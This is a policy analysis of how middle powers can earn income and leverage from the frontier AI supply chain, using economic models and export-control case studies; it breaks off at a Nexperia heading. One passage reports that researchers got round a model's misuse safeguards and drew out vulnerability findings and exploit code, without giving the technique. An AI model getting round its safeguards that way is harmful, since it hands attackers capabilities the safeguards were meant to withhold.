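# How Middle Powers Can Take Part in the Frontier AI Supply Chain

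## Why countries without frontier models risk the harms without the gains

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models available at a given time. US companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build almost all of them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips. Running the trained model to do work for customers, such as writing software or checking a contract, is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the chips and the data centres that house and power them.

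Most countries have no company that builds frontier AI models. Middle powers are the countries in this group with a substantial economy or industry, including most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, also defines them by their aim to influence how AI develops and how governments control it, even though they cannot compete with the two leaders. The institute argues that no country is self-sufficient in AI, not even the United States or China, because the supply chain crosses too many borders.

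### From raw materials to finished goods

Chipmaking starts with wafers of very pure silicon, and specialised chemicals and gases such as helium. Japan is a strong supplier of chipmaking materials, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts wafers and semiconductor materials among the goods that the US technology industry needs from Japan, South Korea and Europe. Machines then print circuits onto the wafers, and the best-known supplier of these machines is ASML in the Netherlands. Factories in Taiwan use such machines to make the processors that US firms like Nvidia design. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large bet that paid off. Processors also need to receive data quickly, so they use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor.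 South Korea is a leading producer of this memory.

Processors and memory go into data centres, which need electricity, land and permits. Norway can supply energy and hosts one large project, which Microsoft is now building out after OpenAI backed out of part of its plan. The models come next in the chain. South Korea's science ministry, using the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea in 2025.

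A model produces designs, code and predictions, but somebody still has to turn them into goods. A new drug needs clinical trials and a plant to make it. A new robot part needs a factory that can build it, test it and record what went wrong. Judith Dada's sketch of national strengths in the Economist, summarised in guywj's *The Future's Not Set*, places Germany's industrial data at this end of the chain.

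### All of the risk, little of the benefit

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks most countries are on course to face the risks of AI without getting the benefits. AI policy usually aims to limit the risks and collect the benefits, but in a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that the default for countries without frontier models is "the exact opposite". The models will affect these countries even if they have no part in making them, but the countries won't automatically get a share of the income or a say in who gets access.

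Cyberattack is the most immediate risk Leicht has in mind. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A country with early access to such a model can use it to find and repair flaws in its banks and power grids, but if the country has to wait, attackers may get a comparable tool first. Leicht points out that an open model only four months behind the frontier would give every terrorist group and hostile state access to each new dangerous capability after four months. Defenders would be able to use those four months to prepare only if they had early access.

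A country that hardly uses AI can still lose jobs to it. Leicht argues that new or foreign firms could hand most of their work to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and undercut firms that do not. A government may respond by making it harder to dismiss workers. Leicht expects this to hold unemployment at perhaps 5% for a year or two, until the protected firms fail together and unemployment jumps to 15%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a model of any economy. The argument assumes that agents are cheaper across whole businesses and that trade stays open enough for foreign firms to compete.

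The same shift would reduce tax revenue. Governments tax wages heavily, through income tax and payroll charges, partly because workers seldom move abroad to avoid tax. They tax company profits more lightly and give generous breaks for investment. Leicht's rough guess is that when revenue moves from labour to AI agents and their infrastructure, the treasury loses half or more of the tax it used to collect on that revenue. The United States faces this problem too, but it can tax the companies that sell the agents. A country that imports the service has less to tax, just when its displaced workers need support.

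Political dependence develops more slowly and is harder to measure. Brookings describes a country that keeps its formal sovereignty but loses practical control over the systems behind its defence, health care and industry. Leicht argues that if a country's economy runs on US models, Washington can cut off access, which would hurt that country far more than the United States. He suggests that, in the extreme case, such a country could not refuse a demand for a military base or a natural resource. Training a model at home removes only part of this dependence. Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops models for robots and other machines, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it subject to US export rules.

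The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Europeans would be able to buy better and cheaper American products, that their purchasing power would rise, and that the United States already outmatches most countries in most fields without disaster. Leicht conceded much of this, agreeing that the near-term economic effect is not catastrophic and that growth in an open market usually helps everyone at first. So the claim that countries without frontier models miss the benefits is too strong if it includes what consumers gain. It holds up better as a claim about relative position, meaning which countries earn the income and which can threaten others.

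Even in that form, the argument depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. If a US firm discovers a new material three months before a European one, and any product takes 24 months to leave the production line, the lead hardly matters. It matters much more if automated factories shorten that cycle, so that each improvement feeds the next, or if the first to discover something can patent it. The argument also depends on how good the alternatives are. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to the frontier at very low cost. Leicht expects them to fall behind, because US labs have more compute, use their own best models to build the next ones, and increasingly hide or restrict what followers need in order to copy them. Winter-Levy treats the size of this gap and the speed of progress as the two unknowns that should decide a middle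 power's strategy.

### The June 2026 suspension

In May 2026, Leicht argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective", a prediction that was tested within a month.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, which had only just opened to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees.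 Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreign attackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

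In a second account, Wired identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, as a company whose Mythos access the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke over alleged ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* dates the order to days before the wider controls. SK Telecom denied the ties. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* adds that its parent, SK Group, has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. SK Group also includes SK hynix, one of the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, but that did not protect SK Telecom.

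The Washington Post, citing two anonymous White House officials, reported that the administration had been weighing controls for several weeks. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays that report and describes a dispute over the access list, to which Anthropic added 50 organisations after submitting 111 for government approval. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* guesses instead that Washington may have wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and used export controls because they were the available tool. These accounts could all be partly true, and each is uncomfortable for foreign governments because nobody outside Washington could have predicted the order or known what would satisfy it.

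The US government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept its limits on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The administration lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised US agencies early access to future models that advance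 capabilities relevant to national security. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. The Commerce Department had approved the launch after further government tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*.

Many observers took the episode as proof of dependence on the United States. Winter-Levy calls it a stark reminder that much of the world relies on "the whims of the U.S. government" for frontier AI. Within two days, Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reported calls for South Korea to use its place in the chip industry as leverage and to develop its own model.

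Leicht disagreed. While Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone, he told 80,000 Hours that the affair was a red herring. He argued that middle powers should want access parity, a guarantee that their markets get the same models as the US commercial market at the same time. The affair did not breach parity, because the United States had no access to Fable 5 either. In his view, the case to fear is Washington letting American firms use a model while barring everyone else. He thinks acute security worries are unlikely to lead to this, because a government with such worries would not leave the model on open sale at home.

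This is accurate for Fable 5, which left every market at the same time and returned to them all together. The government's directive is less reassuring, because it applied only to foreign nationals. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell who was American, and a company with working nationality checks could have complied by cutting off foreigners alone. Access to Mythos 5 also returned unequally. The clearance of 26 June covered a set of US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners. Leicht would answer that parity in the commercial market was never meant to cover tools of that kind, for which he thinks allies must also meet shared security standards. He also granted that the affair had made controls on models a more realistic prospect in Washington, sooner than he had hoped.

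### What countries hold and what their strategies name

Before a government can offer something in return for access, it has to know what it has. Liu and Turobov (2026) attempt an inventory in *AI supply chain country report*, published in November by the University of Cambridge. They divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a single input or service that AI systems need, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. They recorded which elements each of 47 countries and territories takes part in, then compared this with the elements that governments name in 117 policy and regulatory documents, including some from the European Union and the OECD.

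A country can hold a position in an element of the supply chain either because a supplier has its headquarters there or because the mining, manufacturing or service takes place there, whoever owns the operation. The two counts can differ widely. Switzerland has nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including contract assembly and testing of finished chips.

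The difference affects a government's bargaining power. Switzerland can regulate the head offices, but most of the production is subject to other governments' laws. Vietnam can license or halt a plant, but a foreign owner may control the technology and can make its next investment elsewhere. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link amounts to government control.

A map of company headquarters in the AI supply chain shows the United States and China in most or all layers. Most European countries hold several positions in a smaller number of layers, while Japan appears in many layers with fewer elements in each. Many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe appear in only one or two layers. The map counts all of a country's firms that supply the same element as one position, so a near-monopoly counts the same as a single minor producer. The number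 of positions a country holds is therefore a poor measure of how much others depend on it.

The policy documents cover the supply chain much less fully than the inventory does. About a third of all references to specific elements concern four of them: public subsidies and state investment, standards bodies, rules on where data sits, and national or specialised datasets. No document mentions about a third of the 137 elements. Governments tend to write about what is visible in the finished product, such as language models and capital, and to overlook materials, chip design, packaging (the step that joins finished chips into a working unit) and networking hardware.

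Policy documents can also give attention to parts of the supply chain where a country has little industry. India's documents name eight elements related to talent, but this does not show that India has a position in all eight. An industry's absence from such documents is weaker evidence of government neglect than it seems, since a ministry may support chemicals or machinery for decades without calling it AI policy. But a government that has never connected its packaging plants with AI is unlikely to think of them when it negotiates for model access, or when a foreign buyer offers to buy one.

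## How a scarce input earns a share of AI growth

A country can hold a position in the AI supply chain and earn very little from it. Its earnings depend on how much AI users still need its product once AI becomes cheap. During the Industrial Revolution, mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, and hand weavers did well for a while because people still had to turn the yarn into cloth. Then the power loom mechanized weaving too. Leicht uses the weavers as a warning in his January 2025 essay *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*. He also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who said that with massive increases in intelligence "the other constraints in your system become a lot more binding".

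### Two inputs and one output

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. Let Y be output, A the amount of AI, and B the amount of some other input, such as factories or drug trials:

Y = (a·A^r + (1−a)·B^r)^(1/r)

The weight a sets how much AI matters at the start. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r). If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and users spend a larger share of their money on B when AI becomes cheaper. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and that share falls.

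Suppose a is 0.5, the economy starts with one unit of each input, and the market is competitive, so each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Output is then 1, and the suppliers of A and B earn half each. Now suppose AI grows tenfold while B stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output | B's share of income | B's income (0.50 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 99.5% | 1.34 |
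| 0.5 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 73% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 50% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 24% | 1.04 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 9% | 0.50 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or 1.82. Ten times as much AI less than doubles output, and unlimited AI would raise it only to 2. The suppliers of B collect 91% of the income, up from 50%. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, output rises to 4.33 and B's share falls from 50% to 24%.

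B's suppliers earn more than before in every row except the last. At an elasticity of 2, their share halves, but output more than quadruples, so their income doubles. At 0.3, they receive nearly all of the income, but the economy grows so little that they earn less than they would at 0.5. A government that wants higher national income therefore should not simply look for the tightest bottleneck. The share matters more for a country's relative position, which is Leicht's concern.

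These figures are the combined income of all suppliers of B, and one country's part depends on how much its rivals supply. If the elasticity is again 0.5 and one country owns the only unit of B, it earns 1.65. If other countries then add a second unit, the suppliers together earn 2.78, but the first country's income drops to 1.39. If the supply of B instead grows tenfold, as AI did, B's share of income returns to 50%. The first country's unit then earns 0.50, the same as before the AI boom, which is now 5% of output.

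A country therefore does best if it has few rivals and they expand slowly, which is why a shortage has been so profitable for South Korea's memory makers. But high earnings give others a reason to expand. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they gather data. When tasks are complements, investment goes disproportionately to the bottlenecks, which are the tasks with little data where machines are worst, and eventually removes them.

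### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When farms double their output per worker, food gets cheaper, but people do not eat twice as much, so more of their spending goes to things that machines have not made cheap.

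*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the idea to AI. In its model, an economy consists of many tasks that complement each other, and machines do the automated ones. Automating one more task moves income to the owners of machines. Adding more machines to tasks already automated has the opposite effect, because it lowers the price of those tasks faster than it raises the amount people buy. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automated each year, the two effects can balance. In one simulation, the machines' share of income levels off at about a third, and workers keep about two-thirds even though they do fewer and fewer tasks. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

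Economists also call these tasks weak links. The best-known example is the rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather made the seal brittle, and its failure destroyed the shuttle in 1986, no matter how good the other parts were. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) lists ASML's chip-making machines as another example and argues that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

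Jones's calculations show how much a weak link can limit growth. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so he estimates that unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which is half of all inputs. The production function above gives the same figure if AI becomes unlimited and the elasticity is 0.2, but output would double if the elasticity were 0.5. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI.

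An input that everybody needs can still lose its share of income if its supply grows fast enough, which is a risk for anyone who owns a bottleneck. Computers offer some evidence. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and nearly every business uses computers. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is what one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

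Another problem for middle powers is that most weak links are not traded across borders. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes tasks that Jones expects to remain hard to automate for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. American nurses, electricians and teachers do these jobs for Americans, so their wages may rise if AI makes the United States richer, but no foreign country earns anything from that. A middle power needs a scarce input that it can export, such as a lithography machine or a medicine. Tourism also brings in foreign money, but Leicht points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that it rarely exceeds 10% of GDP, even in countries known for it.

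### What the estimates cover

Most estimates of the elasticity concern capital and labour in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two other studies with ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. They use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. All of these values are below 1, which favours the owner of the scarce input.

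But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. This gap is serious because a lathe can replace only some of what a machinist does, while a capable model might replace the designer, the planner and the inspector as well. A government would want to know the elasticity between AI and its own product, such as clinical trials, which the estimates above do not provide.

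Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI labs can replace computing power with researchers, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and they measured how much the labs increased computing power per employee in response. In the simple version of their model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so researchers and computing power replace each other easily. When they account for bigger models requiring bigger experiments, the estimate drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

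They do not know which version is right, and the data are poor. For example, they had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. But the answer matters a great deal to the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If the true figure is near zero, AI systems that do the work of researchers will make chips and chipmaking machines more valuable. If it is 2.58, labs can partly make up for missing chips with better ideas.

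How long weak links will last is also disputed. Jones and Tonetti ran two simulations. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Their history of automation relies on ChatGPT's answers about when machines took over different tasks, a method they call heroic.

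Bayesian Investor thinks this is far too slow and expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers by about 2030. After that, inputs such as energy would still limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. For a middle power, which asset to hold depends partly on who is right. Early robots would hurt a country that sells skilled manual work and help one with spare electricity.

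### Leicht's roadmap

Leicht's essay turns the general idea into advice. Middle powers should not try to build frontier models, because they are too far behind in energy, compute, talent and venture capital. They should get enough compute to run the most crucial AI services at home and put the rest of their effort into a sector that AI makes more valuable. He suggests four kinds of candidate:

- **The compute supply chain**, from raw materials to lithography. The obvious examples are the Netherlands and Taiwan.
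- **Data that others cannot easily get**, especially from industry and strategic uses, where he names Israel and Singapore.
- **Robotics**, and anything else that lets AI act on the physical world. South Korea and Japan do well here.
- **Industrial capacity** in general. Germany and Japan are strong, and Italy and India have a decent share. He particularly values factories that are automated and digitised enough to try out an AI system's proposals quickly and record the results.

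He is wary of office services, which AI companies could replace or move abroad at little cost.

A government choosing among the candidates should look for something that is not itself AI, that AI progress depends on to have effects in the real world, and that plausibly matters to US-China competition. This is a good test of demand, but it leaves out supply. Italian manufacturing could pass it, even though a buyer might find the same parts in Germany or Japan. Given the arithmetic above, a government should also ask how many other countries sell the product and how fast they could make more of it.

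A country should also ask who owns the factory that makes the product. If a foreign investor buys the factory, the profits go abroad and the country keeps only the wages and some of the tax. Leicht worries in the 80,000 Hours interview that this will happen soon, because some US investors already understand what these factories may be worth and many owners do not.

His example is a Germany or Japan that automates its industry further, secures the energy to expand it, removes legal obstacles to using the data it already has, and then buys AI at market prices. He is very optimistic about the effect on exports but gives no estimate. His stronger argument is that the country would still have better factories if AI fell short of expectations. He also thinks voters would accept the plan more easily than a costly bet on AI, because it builds on industries they know and helps companies that already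 have political influence.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings sees the most realistic opening in physical and industrial AI, where US suppliers are less dominant than in general-purpose platforms.

### AI as a multiplier

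Income alone would not make a country important to Washington, but Leicht gives a separate reason why allies could matter. He expects AI to be a force multiplier that makes existing factories, laboratories and armed forces more productive, rather than a source of one decisive weapon for the winner of an AI race. The gains from AI would then be larger for a side with more industrial, scientific and military capacity, which allies can add while the United States and China compete to improve the technology.

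Suppose, for illustration, that US industry has a capacity of 100 and Chinese industry 150. To match China's output, the United States would need AI that multiplies output by 1.5 times as much as China's AI does. If allies contribute another 80, the American side is ahead even with equally good AI. Leicht argues that a US government with a narrow lead would offer access to models, chips and protection in return for such help. He asks whether anyone on the US National Security Council would risk everything on a few months' lead in AI being enough to win without it.

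The argument generously assumes simple multiplication, so that if AI becomes ten times as powerful, an ally's factory becomes ten times as valuable. In the table above, tenfold AI makes a unit of B about 3.3 times as valuable at an elasticity of 0.5, twice as valuable at 2, and no more valuable if AI is a perfect substitute. So the argument is right about the direction of the effect in every case but the last, though the effect may be much smaller than the word "multiplier" suggests.

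The argument also holds only if the race is close. If the United States were far ahead, it could do without the extra capacity. And the capacity helps only if Washington can rely on getting the goods in a crisis, which depends more on politics than on machinery.

### Could the great powers build it themselves?

Middle powers could lose their niches if AI also helps the United States and China build factories, robots and chip-making machines. Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, calls the bottleneck plan "an imperfect fix" because the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its allies out.

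Leicht answers in the 2025 essay that the long history of comparative advantage and the countries' starting positions make this outcome far from certain. Comparative advantage means that a country can gain by importing something even if it makes that thing better than the seller does, because making it at home would take resources away from more valuable work. Suppose a given amount of American capital, energy and skilled work can produce either 10 units of AI or 5 machine tools, while the same amount in Germany can produce either 1 unit of AI or 3 machine tools. America is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of AI for each tool it makes, while Germany gives up only a third of a unit. Both countries gain if America makes AI and trades Germany between a third of a unit and 2 units of it for each tool.

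In the 2026 interview, Leicht applied the same reasoning to AI agents. Inference is limited, so he asked why anyone would use it to replace an ordinary part of the German service sector when the same agents could work on major inventions. This argument is good while agents are scarce, but it fails if they become so abundant that a company can do both. Leicht admits that if cheap AI does all service work, he has no good answer for what the middle powers would live on, and he adds that the United States wouldn't have one either.

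Comparative advantage has other limits. It does not determine the price, so in the example Germany might get anywhere from just over a third of a unit of AI to nearly 2 units for each tool. It also does not account for security. The United States may decide to make certain goods at home, even at a much higher cost, to avoid relying on other countries for them. And the argument is much stronger for the United States than for China, which, as Brookings notes, is already strong in robotics and industrial automation and has less reason to buy them from other countries.

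The advantage may also not last. In the example, if AI made American toolmaking more than six times as productive and did nothing for German toolmaking, making the tools in the United States would become cheaper. Leicht warns that if foreign plants are out of date and hard to connect to AI systems, American firms will find it easier to build new ones at home. If German toolmakers can use the same models, AI raises productivity in both countries, and the Americans have to improve six times as much as the Germans before the advantage moves. If the Germans can't use the models, every new release would bring that shift closer.

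## When a supplier gains bargaining power and how it wears away

A country can earn a lot from a scarce product without gaining influence over its customers' governments, and it can gain influence while earning almost nothing. Oil refineries use catalysts containing lanthanum, a rare-earth metal, to turn crude oil into petrol, diesel and military jet fuel. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University calculates that the United States has taken about 64% of China's lanthanum oxide exports since January 2023. The oxide cost about $1 a kilogram in 2025, too little to cover the costs of most producers outside China. China makes very little from these sales, but an embargo could disrupt American fuel production until another supplier started providing the metal.

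A supplier has leverage when it can change another government's decision because losing its product would harm that government's country. The supplier's income depends on what buyers pay, but its leverage depends on how much a cutoff would harm them and whether they believe the supplier would carry it out.

### Three ideas about dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways trade makes a country powerful in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. A country can import goods that strengthen it directly, such as materials for weapons. It can also gain influence over a partner that would suffer if the trade ended, especially if the partner would need a long time to find other buyers or suppliers.

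A country's bargaining power depends heavily on its size relative to its trading partner. Suppose two countries trade goods worth 10 with each other, and the smaller country's total trade is 40 while the larger country's is 1,000. Those goods make up a quarter of the smaller country's trade and 1% of the larger country's, so the larger country can threaten to stop trading them at little cost to itself. A middle power dealing with the United States is usually in the weaker position.

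Total trade can be misleading, though, because a factory may stop for lack of one cheap part. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks in which money, data or goods pass through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. One example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks under US and European pressure. A small country can host a hub, but to use that position it needs suitable laws and institutions, and it has to resist larger countries that want to use the hub themselves.

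Japan has made a national strategy out of similar ideas. In December 2020, a policy group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed that the country pursue strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. The first means depending less on other countries for essential goods. The second means supplying things that other countries' industries cannot do without, so that those countries hesitate to put pressure on Japan. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) similarly advises middle powers to keep such positions as a deterrent and avoid using them routinely.

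Being indispensable in one field does not protect a country that is vulnerable in another. Japan makes chemicals and machines that chipmakers around the world need, yet China blacklisted twenty Japanese companies in February 2026. Japan still relies on China for about 70% of its rare-earth supply chain, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

### When a threat works

A chokepoint is a position in a supply chain that buyers cannot quickly replace or design around. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, argues that holding one is only the first of three conditions for leverage:

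1. The leading power cannot easily find a substitute for the product.
2. Losing the product would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for as long as it needs to. Escalation may be vertical, in the same supply chain, or horizontal, in another field such as finance or defence.

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, bases these conditions on interviews with former US and Dutch officials about export controls on ASML's machines.

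Suppose a supplier wants a concession, such as guaranteed access to a frontier model. Granting it would gain the supplier 20 and lose the buyer 30. If the supplier cut off its product, the buyer would lose 50 and the supplier would lose 10. If the buyer believes the threat, it should concede, because losing 30 is better than losing 50. The supplier also has a reason to carry out the threat, since it would lose 10 to gain something worth 20.

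Now suppose the buyer would retaliate with tariffs that cost the supplier another 15. Carrying out the threat would then cost the supplier 25 to win something worth 20. It would do better to back down, and a buyer that knows this can refuse. The threat fails even though the buyer would still lose twice as much as the supplier from the cut-off itself, which meets the second condition.

In practice, the buyer has to guess how likely the supplier is to cut it off. If it puts the chance at p, its expected loss from refusing is 50p, so it should accept a concession that loses it 30 only if p is above 60%. For a concession that loses it 10, p only has to be above 20%. A middle power whose threat is doubtful is therefore more likely to win small concessions than large ones.

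The second condition also leaves out how much the buyer cares about the issue. A buyer will not give up something worth 60 to avoid losing 50, even if the supplier would lose nothing.

### Japan's limits on chip chemicals, 2019

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea. Chipmakers use two of them, hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean silicon wafers, and photoresist as the light-sensitive coating for printing circuits. The third, fluorinated polyimide, goes into flexible screens. From 4 July, Japanese exporters needed a separate licence for each contract. Japan's government said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News media mostly saw the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings in 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour during the Second World War.

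*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that Japan's controls cut its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the first three months. The estimate comes from comparing these exports with Japan's exports of similar products and its sales to other countries. Makioka and Zhang had earlier put the fall at 87.9%. South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed, because it bought more from suppliers elsewhere, including Taiwan and the United States.

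Japan had a much stronger position in photoresist, supplying 88% of South Korea's imports in 2018, but it used that position less. The controls covered only the photoresist used for the most advanced chips, under 1% of the trade category by quantity. Even so, Samsung began buying this type from a joint venture in Belgium partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. JSR could still earn money from Samsung, but the Japanese government lost some of its leverage over Samsung.

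The harm to South Korean chipmakers was smaller than many had feared. Haggard and Kim (2020), in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, report that Japan blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months, yet they found no statistically significant change in the Korean chip sector's profitability. That comparison covers only the first three months, when the memory market was already weak, so it could miss later costs. Japanese suppliers also suffered. Stella Chemifa, which makes hydrogen fluoride, saw its quarterly operating profit fall by 88%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*

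South Korea retaliated by tightening its own export controls on Japan and nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence. The dispute lasted until March 2023, when a new South Korean president proposed paying the forced-labour victims from a Korean fund. Japan agreed to lift its controls ten days later. The change of government is a better explanation for Japan's apparent success than Japan's controls, which by then were causing South Korea little trouble.

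### China's rare-earth controls, 2025

China had a much stronger position in rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) puts China's share at 91% of refining and 94% of production of the main type of permanent magnet. On 4 April 2025, in response to US tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

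China's magnet exports in May were 73.4% lower than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025) reports that the United States received 46 tons that month and 619 tons in July, after the two governments agreed to a first truce. In the meantime, carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed factories.

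China's lost sales were small compared with the harm to its customers. An electric car motor contains about 1 to 2 kilograms of these magnets, and the main rare-earth material in them cost an average of $69 a kilogram in 2025. A carmaker without the magnets could not finish a car worth hundreds of times as much.

In October, China announced wider controls that would have covered foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of their value. The United States threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi reached a deal at the end of the month. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also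 lists Chinese promises to buy soybeans and restrict the ingredients of fentanyl, so rare earths were only part of the bargain.

China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. The Center on Global Energy Policy found that magnet shipments to the United States were 22% lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that after another summit in May 2026, Washington no longer claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls. In November, China extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

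China's case is the clearest success of the three, and it met all three conditions. But it is a poor model for a middle power because few other countries could have endured a tariff war with the United States. US tariffs on Chinese goods were still higher after the deal than at the start of 2025.

### The Nexperia dispute, 2025

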